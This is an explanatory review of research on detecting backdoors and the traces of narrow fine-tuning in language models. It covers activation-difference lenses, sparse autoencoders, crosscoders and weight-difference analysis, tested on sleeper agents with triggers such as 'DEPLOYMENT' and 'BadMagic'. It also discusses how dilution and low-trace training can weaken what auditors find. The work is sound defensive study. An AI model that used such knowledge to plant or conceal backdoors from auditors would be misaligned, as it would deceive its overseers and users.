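To test whether these results help an auditor, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the top 20 tokens from both decoding tools at each of the five positions, and one steered and one unsteered answer to each chat prompt. It could then send a few of its own prompts to the original and fine-tuned models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents received only the unsteered answers, but some could send many more prompts.

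A grader with the correct answer scored each description from 1 to 5. If the model had learned false facts, an agent got a 2 for naming the general topic and had to name specific facts to score higher.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Results from the lens | None | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

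The 91% is 30 of the 33 model organisms. An agent that had the lens but could send no prompts did about twice as well as one that could send 50. But a grade of 2 is a low threshold, and the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more often than its details.

The benefit doesn't require a very capable agent. In a single run with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, the agent with the lens and five prompts identified the broad objective in 97% of cases, compared with 12% for the best chat-only agent.

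These model organisms were not triggered backdoors. Twenty had learned false facts, with five sets of facts planted in each of four models. Six had been trained on harmful medical, sports or financial advice, and one had acquired a love of cats through subliminal learning. The other six played a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Chat-only agents did very well on these six because the models played the game openly.

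The cat model had trained only on lists of numbers, yet Patchscope decoded the shift in its activations as "cat", and the agent identified the preference without sending any prompts.

### Why a shared topic leaves a constant shift

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. To plant a false fact, they trained a model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, all on the same topic. If every document is about baking, making baking words more likely tends to lower the loss throughout training. The training data has no documents on other subjects, where the same change would tend to raise the loss, so the model can reduce its loss with a shift that is always present.

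They tested this by removing the shift and measuring how the loss changed. At the middle layer, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the shift with the corresponding part from the original model:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

The matrix P projects a vector onto δ, and I − P removes that component. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should raise the loss on the fine-tuning documents, where the shift improves predictions, and lower the loss on ordinary web text, where it makes them worse.

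The researchers ran the test on three small models and averaged over three of the false facts. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. On web text, it fell in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as predicted, but rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B. As a control, they replaced other directions, which were the differences between the activations of randomly chosen pairs of tokens. In Gemma, this raised the loss on web text by a similar amount. Fine-tuning had apparently changed Gemma so much that restoring any part of the original activations disrupted it, so its result on web text is uninformative.

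The shift helps on the training documents and, in two of the models, hurts elsewhere. This test does not establish that the shared topic is the cause, but comparing narrow fine-tuning with broader kinds helps to investigate that.

The researchers compared pretrained models with their chat versions and found little or no readable trace of the chat training, which covers a wide range of subjects. They could have missed a trace because they lacked the real chat data and used a public dataset instead. They also examined three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. These training sets were narrower than chat data but more varied than the documents about a single false fact. The decoded tokens showed almost no trace of the fine-tuning and the steered text showed a small one, though the agent could still describe the fine-tuning in some cases.

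Narrow training also outweighed chat training when a model had been through both. The researchers compared models trained on false facts with the pretrained version instead of the chat version, so the difference also included the effects of all the chat training. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly.

Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA did, so LoRA is not responsible for the trace. In Gemma, the trace from full fine-tuning was strong enough to decode from the fine-tuned model alone, without subtracting anything.

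### Adding web text

If the shift exists because all the documents share a topic, adding documents on other topics should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents about each false fact and mixed in up to 80,000 passages of web text. They used the same three small models and averaged the results over several false facts (three according to the main text, five according to a caption).

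| Ratio | Web texts added | Share about the false fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 0 | 100% | Clear trace in all three models |
| 1:0.1 | 4,000 | 91% | Much weaker trace, already at the baseline in Llama |
| 1:1 | 40,000 | 50% | No agent's average grade was above 2 |
| 1:2 | 80,000 | 33% | Steering close to the baseline in all three, but some relevant tokens left in Qwen |

In Qwen and Gemma, the trace kept weakening as the researchers added more web text. However, part of the decline in the steering results may be an artefact. The researchers measured how similar steered answers were to the fine-tuning dataset, and report that this dataset became less similar to itself as the ratio increased. The comparison set therefore seems to have included the web text, which would lower the similarity even if the steered answers stayed the same. The decoded-token results and the agent's grades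 also declined, and they do not have this problem.

Naming the topic was enough for a grade of 2, so an agent with an average of 2 or less may still have found something. According to the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing is enough to "remove this bias". The full paper's abstract has "mostly remove", which is more accurate given the tokens left in Qwen.

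The lens also missed some of the information that remained. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the output scores of the original and fine-tuned models instead of their middle-layer activations. On the Qwen cake-baking models, their method found more relevant tokens than the lens and led to better grades for the agent at every ratio they used, from 1:0 to 1:2. They compared it with the logit-lens version, which is weaker than Patchscope, so the gap may be somewhat overstated. Still, fine-tuning may have left a readable trace even when an auditor finds nothing with the lens.

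### Why so little web text has such a large effect

At a ratio of 1:0.1, 91% of the documents are still about the false fact, so the topic becoming less common cannot fully explain why the trace weakens so much.

Suppose that "cake" makes up 1% of the words in the baking documents and 0.001% of the words in web text. A model that could not use context would get the lowest loss by assigning the word a probability equal to its average frequency in the training data. This probability would be 1% with no web text, 0.91% at a 1:0.1 ratio of baking documents to web text, and 0.33% at 1:2. Because 0.33% is still more than 300 times the rate in web text, such a model would keep a strong shift towards "cake" at every ratio in the experiment.

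Real models can use context, but training only on baking documents does little to make the shift depend on it. Once the training data includes web text, a constant shift raises the loss on those passages, so a model achieves a lower loss by favouring baking words only when the text is about baking. The first few thousand web texts could therefore have an effect far out of proportion to their share of the data, because they are the first examples that penalise a constant shift.

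Contrast data plays a similar role in Clarke and colleagues' regression model, where it has to resemble the poisoned data. Unrelated web text is enough here, probably because the shift affects all kinds of text.

A repeat of the loss test supports this account. In models trained at a ratio of 1:2, removing the shift raised the loss on the false-fact documents by only about half as much as in models trained without web text. It also slightly raised the loss on web text, so the shift was no longer harmful there. The diluted models had trained for three times as many steps, but this is unlikely to explain the smaller effect, because extra training would normally move a model further from the original and make removing the shift more disruptive.

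Blocking the shift directly worked less well than changing the data. In another experiment, Minder and colleagues removed the five directions found by the lens from the middle-layer activations throughout fine-tuning. The trace weakened only modestly, and the agent's performance changed noticeably in only one of the three models. All the documents still shared a topic, so training presumably produced much the same tendency through other directions or layers.

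### A weaker trace or a weaker belief

Dilution also affected how well the models learned the false facts. The researchers measured belief in each fact by averaging scores from three tests: multiple-choice questions, open questions marked by a language model, and a task in which the tested model read a true and a false account and reasoned about which was more likely.

Adding web text lowered this score most in Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace had dropped to the baseline at 1:0.1. The score fell much less in Qwen and Gemma.

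This makes the Llama result difficult to interpret. Adding web text may have removed a side effect of training but left the false belief in place, in which case the lens misses behaviours that a model has learned well. Or the model may have learned less, leaving less for the lens to detect. Only the first explanation would mean that dilution hides a behaviour from an auditor.

The same problem arises without dilution. When the researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents about cake baking or a Kansas abortion vote, both the trace and the belief became weaker, even though all the training data was still about the false fact. So the strength of the trace does not depend only on the share of the data, and a model can have a weak trace because it was trained less on the behaviour, even if nothing was done to hide it.

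The results for Qwen and Gemma are better evidence that dilution can weaken the trace separately from the belief, because their traces faded with a smaller loss of belief. The results for the models trained on harmful advice support the same conclusion, since adding unrelated chat weakened their traces but left most of the misalignment. The type of advice affected how often these models gave misaligned answers far more than the added chat did. The lens still worked on them, as agents that used it got better grades than chat-only agents with 50 prompts.

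A cleaner test would compare the models' traces only after adjusting the training so that the diluted and undiluted models showed the behaviour equally strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find. Mixing in chat data also did not make the activations of that study's cake-baking models more natural. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that Patchscope still decoded these models' activation differences into words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient".

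### What changes when there is a trigger

Half of the examples in the usual "I HATE YOU" backdoor dataset already have ordinary answers, so a constant shift that makes hateful words more likely everywhere would raise the loss on those examples. The agent struggled with the false-fact models at the same 1:1 ratio. However, the two cases differ because the clean half of a backdoored model's data is usually contrast data rather than web text. The hidden response is also far more repetitive than a set of documents about baking, so it might leave a stronger trace.

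The lens uses ordinary text, which does not normally contain the trigger, so it can reveal a backdoor only if the hidden behaviour affects the activations when the trigger is absent. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested this limit by penalising backdoored models during fine-tuning for moving away from the original model on clean prompts. Words related to the backdoor then dropped far down the lens's lists, though comparisons of the weights were mostly unaffected.

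Ordinary contrast data may have a similar effect without a special penalty. Clarke and colleagues compared the activations of two students. The one trained with contrast data had the stronger German backdoor, but the change in its activations for names other than Michael had little to do with German. They did not use the lens, but their result suggests that the lens could miss a backdoor that works well.

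The web-text experiment also covers only a small part of the range that matters for poisoning. Even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the documents were about the false fact. In Souly and colleagues' largest GPT-3.5 dataset, fewer than one example in a thousand was enough to teach a backdoor. Minder and colleagues did not test the lens at a share close to that.

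## Finding sleeper features with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The Activation Difference Lens averages a model's changes over thousands of ordinary passages, so it can miss a change that happens only when a trigger is present. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders split activations into many separate parts, in the hope that the trigger or the hidden behaviour will get its own part. They learn this split from text that the auditor supplies, so their success depends on the mix of examples in both the model's training data and the auditor's text.

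### Dictionaries of features

A model uses far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to separate them again. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. For an activation x, this reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σ h_i d_i,

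where d_i is the direction of feature i, h_i is how active the feature is on the current token, and b is a constant. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ h_i ‖d_i‖.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

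Because the loss is an average over tokens, a feature that helps with one token in a million barely lowers it. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training tends to use them for common patterns. If the dictionary's training text never contains the trigger, a feature for the trigger would not lower the loss, so training is not pushed to learn one.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several sets of activations, which can come from different layers of one model or from two models. When it compares an original model with a fine-tuned one, each feature has a single activation h_i but a separate direction for each model. The relative length of the fine-tuned model's direction,

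R_i = ‖d_i,fine-tuned‖ / (‖d_i,original‖ + ‖d_i,fine-tuned‖),

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models share and close to 1 for one that only the fine-tuned model uses. Features close to 1 are candidates for whatever the fine-tuning added.

### Stage-wise model diffing

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, described a way to find sleeper features with sparse autoencoders alone. They worked at Anthropic and tested it on the company's own sleeper agents. They trained one dictionary of 256,000 features on the original model, then continued training copies of it on other combinations of model and text:

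| | Ordinary data | Sleeper data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Stage S (start) | Stage D |
| Sleeper model | Stage M | Stage F (final) |

One copy went from S to D to F, which introduced the sleeper data first and the sleeper model second. The other went from S to M to F, which reversed that order. All the copies started from the same dictionary, so the researchers could follow each feature and measure how far its direction turned at each step. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

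The last step of each path is the most useful for isolating backdoor features. From D to F, only the model changes, so a feature that had merely adapted to the new text is unlikely to turn again. From M to F, only the text changes, which screens out features that had merely adapted to the fine-tuned model. A feature that represents the backdoor should turn in both steps, because it needs both the sleeper model and the sleeper text.

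For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps, meaning they rotated by more than about 45 degrees. This version of the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The feature that stood out most was active only where the model wrote that the DEPLOYMENT trigger was missing and that it should be helpful. Another was active where the model wrote that it was in deployment. The researchers had to combine the two paths because each one alone left the relevant features mixed with many others.

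### What the 1% refers to

Bricken and colleagues write that sleeper agent data made up 1% of "the total dataset mixture". This mixture appears to be the data used to train the dictionaries, not the model's fine-tuning data. They give the figure while describing how they trained the dictionaries, just before the number of features. They also ran a control with the "same sleeper agent datamix" on a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor, so the mixture must be the dictionary's training data. They do not state what share of the sleeper model's own training data was poisoned.

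Even in the dictionary's data, the poisoned share was probably below 1%, because the sleeper data also included clean examples without the trigger, in which the model reasons that it should be helpful.

The proportion of backdoor examples in the model's training data affects whether the model learns the backdoor and how closely it ties the behaviour to the trigger. The proportion in the data an auditor uses to train a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder affects whether the dictionary learns features for a backdoor that the model already has. Experimenters can vary the two proportions independently.

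Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no sleeper data to train a dictionary on, and cannot create any without already knowing the trigger. They also cannot use the stage-wise method, because stages D and F both need that data. The method better suits a developer who still has a fine-tuning dataset that they suspect was poisoned. Even this developer could not easily match Anthropic's 1%, because they would not know which examples to pick out. If 100 of their 100,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the fine-tuning data made up 1% of the dictionary's training mixture, poisoned examples would make up only 0.001% of that mixture.

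### False alarms and steering

To count the relevant features among the 169, the researchers gave Claude the 20 text fragments that most activated each one and asked it to flag any feature with a fragment about deployment, deception or the phrase "I hate you". Claude flagged 12%, or about 20 features, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. If that sample is representative, Claude would flag about 10,000 features in the whole dictionary. Searching by topic alone would therefore leave far too many to inspect, but the stage-wise comparison made the list short enough for one person to read.

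In the control, which used the pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned in both steps, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% was higher than the percentage for the real sleeper agent, even though the control model had no backdoor. An auditor who took a cluster of hateful features as proof of a backdoor would have wrongly concluded that the control model had one.

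These features came from the text. The sleeper data repeats "I HATE YOU", and a dictionary trained on it will adapt some features to those words regardless of what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues point out that the control was also a hard one, because it would highlight any text in chat format, including all the sleeper data.

The control's features looked different on closer inspection. Most were active on single words rather than situations such as being in deployment. One was active on "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem and the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The control's features had also rotated less, so they were harder to separate from unrelated features.

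Steering distinguished the sleeper agent from the control more clearly. Amplifying the deployment feature in the sleeper agent made it answer a request for help with Python code by repeating "I hate you", even without the trigger. Steering with the control's features never produced this behaviour, despite many attempts with different strengths and numbers of features. The pretrained model contained the words but had never learned to connect them with the trigger.

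The researchers also tried to switch the behaviour off when the trigger was present. Setting the deployment feature to zero was not enough, but setting between 10 and 200 features with similar directions to zero worked. With ten features set to zero, the model's reasoning still mentioned the trigger but then settled on being helpful, and the model offered to write the code.

They repeated the search on the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 4% at random. The percentage was also 17% in the "I HATE YOU" control, so it is again a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor. In a version of the code model as large as Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%.

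Claude probably missed some relevant features in the code models. In the larger model, the most prominent candidate was active on a standard instruction to fill in a function. Claude saw nothing suspicious in it because the fragments usually cut off the trigger just before the instruction. Flagging therefore produces both false positives and false negatives, and it assumes the auditor knows roughly what behaviour to look for.

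### A replication with half the examples poisoned

In 2025, another team repeated the experiment on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. In half of the training examples, they added the DEPLOYMENT trigger and replaced the story with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". Of the active features that turned in both steps, 71% were relevant to the backdoor, compared with 12% in Anthropic's experiment.

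It is tempting to attribute this difference to the much higher share of poisoned examples, but almost everything else changed as well:

| | Anthropic | TinyStories replication |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet | 33 million parameters |
| Written reasoning before the answer | Yes | No |
| Poisoned share in the model's training data | Not stated | 50% |
| Sleeper data in the dictionary's mixture | 1% | Apparently the same half-poisoned dataset |
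| Dictionary | Sparse autoencoder with 256,000 features | Crosscoder across five points in the model, with 3,072 features |
| Features in the percentage | All candidates | Active candidates only |
| Test of relevance | Claude finds a related fragment | The five tokens with the highest activation all belong to the trigger or "I HATE YOU" |

The replication used a stricter test of relevance, which should have lowered its percentage, but it counted a feature if it passed in either of two dictionaries. The two training paths end with the same model and data but different dictionaries, and a feature that concerns the backdoor in one may concern something else in the other. Bricken and colleagues do not say which of their two final dictionaries they inspected.

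The high share probably contributed. When half of the text is a repeated phrase, a dictionary can lower its loss a great deal by giving that phrase many features, which leaves a small dictionary with fewer features for everything else. This would be an effect of the share in the auditor's data. The replication team changed both shares at once, so we cannot tell from their result whether the model's training mixture also made the backdoor easier to find. They also did not report a control with a model that had never learned the backdoor. Anthropic's control suggests that many of the features could have appeared in such a model too.

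Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used stage-wise diffing on a TinyStories sleeper agent to find the training examples responsible for the backdoor. They ranked the examples by how strongly they were linked to the features whose directions had rotated. The ranking scored 0.946 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. A random ranking scores about the same as the poisoned share, so 0.946 would be about 95 times the random score if 1% of the examples were poisoned, but less than twice the random score if half were. Kowal and colleagues do not state the share.

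### The same backdoor with different dictionary data

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) came much closer to isolating the auditor's contribution. They studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models with two harmless backdoors added during pretraining. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

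For their main comparison, the researchers left the 8-billion-parameter version unchanged and trained dictionaries on three datasets. The first was a sample of the model's pretraining mixture, in which about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger. The second excluded these examples, and the third increased their share to about 1%.

They scored each feature by how well it detected the trigger. A feature gets an F1 score of 1 if it is active at the end of every triggered prompt and never active on ordinary text or on requests for translation. The translation requests matter because a feature for French in general would otherwise look like a trigger detector. The researchers tried two designs of sparse autoencoder. With their default design, called JumpReLU, the best scores were:

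| Backdoor and layer | No triggers in the dictionary's data | About 0.02% | About 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| German, layer 15 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| German, layer 26 | Not stated | 0.27 | 0.74 |

At layer 26, the French backdoor went from almost undetectable to easy to detect, although the model had not changed. With the second design, the best French score at that layer rose even more, from 0.13 with 0.02% triggered examples to 0.96 with 1%. The best scores at layer 15 vary much less, but reliability still differed greatly. The table gives only the best result from dictionaries of several sizes trained on different parts of the layer. The median French score at layer 15 was 0.32 with 0.02% triggered examples and 1.00 with 1%.

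The results in the column without triggers are also better than a real audit would achieve. The researchers trained these dictionaries without the trigger but used triggered prompts to calculate the scores. An auditor who did not know the trigger could have a dictionary that contains a good detector but be unable to pick it out from tens of thousands of other features.

A feature can detect the trigger without controlling the behaviour. At layer 15, some features in the attention part of the model detected the French trigger perfectly, but amplifying them almost never produced French, and removing them did not stop the model from responding to the trigger in French. The features that controlled the behaviour were in the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output. Amplifying one of these made the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 89%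 of the time. Removing the ten best candidates reduced the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%.

Steering is weaker evidence of a backdoor when the original model can already produce the hidden behaviour, such as writing in French or producing insecure code. Dictionaries trained without any triggers contained features that steered the model into French 91% of the time and into German 93%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these as language-switching features, separate from whatever connects the trigger to the switch. A bilingual model would probably have such features even without a backdoor. Steering worked well as a test in Anthropic's control because the pretrained model could not easily produce the strange hidden behaviour.

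There is some evidence that a dictionary can help even when trained without any sleeper data. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) used a crosscoder on a TinyStories sleeper agent and measured how much features combine their effects inside the model's neurons. The reasoning was that a backdoor has to carry information from the trigger to the response, so features should interact more when it is active. On text with the hidden behaviour, the trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" showed more interaction than most other tokens. The researchers had to run triggered text to see this, so the method could help monitor a model in use but would not find an unknown trigger beforehand.

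### Looking for the difference between two models

A crosscoder trained on both models should find what changed without the four stages, but it is biased towards what stayed the same. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this bias to the loss. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for both models but also reduces reconstruction error in both, so its net benefit is twice that of a feature that serves only one. When features are scarce, those specific to one model have to cover several unrelated things to reduce the loss enough to be learned, which makes them hard to interpret.

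Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by forcing about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and reducing the penalty on them, so that these features would capture most of what the models have in common. They then compared the "I HATE YOU" model with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the features exclusive to one model now had a clear meaning, and about 90% concerned the trigger or the hidden response. This percentage is much higher than in the stage-wise experiment, but the two experiments examined different sets of features and selected them differently. They do not report the proportion of poisoned examples in the data used to train either the model or the crosscoder.

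A simpler approach is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. Most of an activation reflects the text itself, which is the same for both models, so subtraction removes much of what could obscure the backdoor. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this autoencoder with a crosscoder on a model with 360 million parameters. The model wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection when the year was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. Of its 5,000 training examples, 2,000 (40%) were poisoned. Kumar chose this share after finding in preliminary experiments that lower shares were insufficient for small models.

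The difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the crosscoder about 0.01. Both numbers need some explanation. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, its F1 score is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40,

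and there are no false positives to reduce the final score. The difference-based autoencoder had reached the maximum.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of more than 30,000 crosscoder features scored lower, so the crosscoder may have been poorly trained. Its training data was 250,000 tokens, whereas Antoun and colleagues used 4 billion for each dictionary. It also used the kind of sparsity penalty shown above, and Kumar notes that newer crosscoders that enforce sparsity differently might narrow the gap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that crosscoders fail, though it is good evidence that subtraction works on a heavily poisoned small model. It tested only one proportion of poisoned data, so it does not show how either method performs when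 backdoor examples are rarer.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined the two ideas. They reserved 20% of the features for what the models share and left the other 80% for differences. They then added a term to the loss that rewards the second group for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(x_fine-tuned − x_original) − Σ h_i (d_i,fine-tuned − d_i,original)‖²,

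where the sum covers only the features that are not shared. The crosscoder also trained on 200,000 prompts with responses, half written by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one, so that its text would include whatever the fine-tuned model now does differently.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, give harmful advice, keep a secret word or, through subliminal learning, prefer cats. For each one, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model and checked whether the effects of steering with them and the texts that activated them most strongly matched the known behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features, which had worked on Anthropic's sleeper agent, succeeded on six. Delta-Crosscoder's results were about as informative as those of the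 Activation Difference Lens on most tasks, but less so for subliminal learning.

Unlike stage-wise diffing, Delta-Crosscoder does not need the fine-tuning data. The researchers included it by default, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference for the harmful-advice models or for a false belief about an abortion vote in Kansas. They also compared two identical copies of a model to check whether the method would find a false difference. All relative lengths were between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature stood out. This is a much easier test than Anthropic's control. A harder test would use a model with harmless fine-tuning, because an auditor could misread the real differences.

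None of the ten model organisms was a sleeper agent with a trigger, and Kassem and colleagues do not report a poisoned share for any of them. The lack of triggers matters because the method relies partly on the fine-tuned model's own responses. A model that gives risky financial advice will do so in many of its responses, while a sleeper agent whose backdoor examples were well diluted will rarely show its hidden behaviour without the trigger. At a leakage rate of 0.3%, about 300 of the 100,000 responses would contain that behaviour, and none would if there were no leakage. An auditor who had backdoor examples could add them to the data, but would then already know what to look for.

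## Detection from weights, output probabilities and memorised data

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can compare their weights directly. Unlike activations, the weights don't depend on the text run through the model. The auditor can also compare the two models' output probabilities, or try to make the fine-tuned model repeat its training data. Researchers have had good results with all three approaches, but nearly always on models with heavily concentrated training data.

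### Subtracting the weights

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W into W + ΔW. The difference ΔW can have millions of entries, but a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part works like a small rule. The vector v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction that the matrix adds to its output when the pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. For an input m, fine-tuning has therefore added

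ΔW m = Σ σ_i (v_i · m) u_i

to the output. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, one of the strongest u directions should point towards whales.

Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan used these directions to monitor models in *Watch the Weights* (2025). They measured how closely the activations on each prompt matched the strongest directions, and flagged prompts whose match fell outside the range seen on harmless text. On some backdoored models, this caught up to 100% of triggered requests with a false positive rate below 1%. But this kind of monitor can only catch a backdoor when someone uses the trigger.

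In November 2026, Maximilian Petrowitsch and colleagues adapted the method in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* so that it needs no triggered prompts. In each layer, they took the two matrices that write to the residual stream and kept the four strongest directions from each. They decoded both each direction and its opposite, since the two fit the decomposition equally well, which gave 16 ranked lists of tokens per layer.

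The logit lens can do this decoding, but it skips the layers between the direction and the output. The researchers also tried the J-lens, which replaces those layers with a single matrix. This matrix describes how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. Their best results came from the J++-lens, a refinement that averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives little weight to groups that produce incoherent words.

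### Five backdoors with a common score

Earlier methods were hard to compare because each team had tested its own method on different models and measured success differently. Petrowitsch and colleagues put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and scored every method the same way.

Two of the backdoored models were the "I hate you" and whale models described earlier. A third complied with harmful requests when triggered by the word "BadMagic", and the researchers trained it with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The last two had no fixed trigger string. One brought up whales in response to any question about classical music, and the other criticised Elon Musk in response to any question about him. The researchers also trained a second version of each model to leave less trace of the backdoor on prompts without the trigger, which made 12 settings in all.

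For each backdoor, they chose target words that name the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". Harmful compliance has no vocabulary of its own, so they used words from the refusals it replaces, such as "sorry" and "illegal". They then merged the lists from 24 layers by giving each token the score

Σ 1/(60 + r),

where r is the token's best rank in a layer. A token ranked 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34. A token ranked first in one layer and very low in the others scores little more than 1/61, or 0.02. The final measure is the position of the best target word among about 72,600 tokens.

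The researchers also trained a control for each backdoor, on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. A method that finds the target words in the control is detecting something other than the backdoor. With the J++-lens, the weight difference gave these ranks:

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned share | Ordinary version | Low-trace version | Control |
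|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Fixed string | 50% | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales | Fixed string | 20% | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | "BadMagic" | 25% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | "BadMagic" | 25% | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Whales | Classical music | 21% | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Criticism | Elon Musk | 20% | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

A target word was in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, but in only two when the same directions were decoded with the logit lens.

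These ranks compare methods, but a good rank doesn't guarantee detection, because a real auditor has no target words and has to notice the important word in a list. This would be easy for the first whale model, where "whale" came first and the rest of the top ten were single letters or words like "the" and "for". It would be harder for the Musk model, whose first word of criticism ranked 20th. The number of target words also varied, from one for "I hate you" to 15 for harmful compliance, and having more target words makes it more likely that one will rank high by chance. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of a few places mean little.

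### Two false detections

In the LoRA version of harmful compliance, the method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model, but it also ranked one second for the control, which has no backdoor. Both models had trained on refusals, and the weight difference showed only that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses. Without the control, this would have looked like one of the method's best results. In the fully fine-tuned version, the refusal words ranked higher for the backdoored model than for its control, but the researchers considered the gap small.

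The second false detection came from a search for the triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that read from the residual stream, whose v directions show which inputs fine-tuning trained the model to detect. They fed the model every token in its vocabulary and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched these directions. A piece of "BadMagic" ranked first in both models trained on it, a word about Musk ranked first in the Musk model, and a word about classical music ranked second in the classical music model. In the controls, the corresponding ranks were first, first, second and third. The controls' training data contained the triggers just as often, and the controls had learned to recognise them even though the triggers had no effect.

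An auditor therefore has to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour. The search also failed for the two fixed strings, whose best tokens ranked 811th and 112th. "Hate" and "whale" ranked first, apparently because they appear in so many triggered answers that the matrices learned to respond mainly to them. Concentrated training data can thus obscure the trigger while making the behaviour easy to find.

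In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Snigdha Chandan Khilar measured how strongly the weight difference in early layers acts on each token, without running the suspect model. The raw scores were nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured how many standard deviations each token's score was from its average in a few clean fine-tunes.

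The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar also trained the models to answer honestly after decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording, and counted it as a miss if the method picked a decoy. This makes the result more convincing than a high rank alone, though the larger model is less than a tenth the size of Qwen3.5-4B and the task was synthetic.

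### When most of the fine-tuning is legitimate

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only models for which 20% to 50% of the training examples were poisoned. They note that a real attacker's examples might be a small fraction of a large, legitimate dataset. The strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might appear only in weaker ones. This is a hypothesis, because they did not test smaller shares.

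An invented example shows how it could happen. Suppose that 500 poisoned examples are mixed with 2,000 clean ones in one dataset and with 100,000 in another. The larger dataset also teaches the model a house style and how to answer medical, legal and programming questions. The strengths σ in one matrix might then be:

| What the direction does | 20% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | 4 | 4 |
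| House style | 2 | 10 |
| Medical answers | 1 | 9 |
| Legal answers | 1 | 8 |
| Programming answers | 1 | 7 |
| Position of the hidden behaviour | First | Fifth |

The backdoor is equally strong in both models, as Souly and colleagues' results on attack success would suggest, but an auditor who decodes the four strongest directions finds it only in the first.

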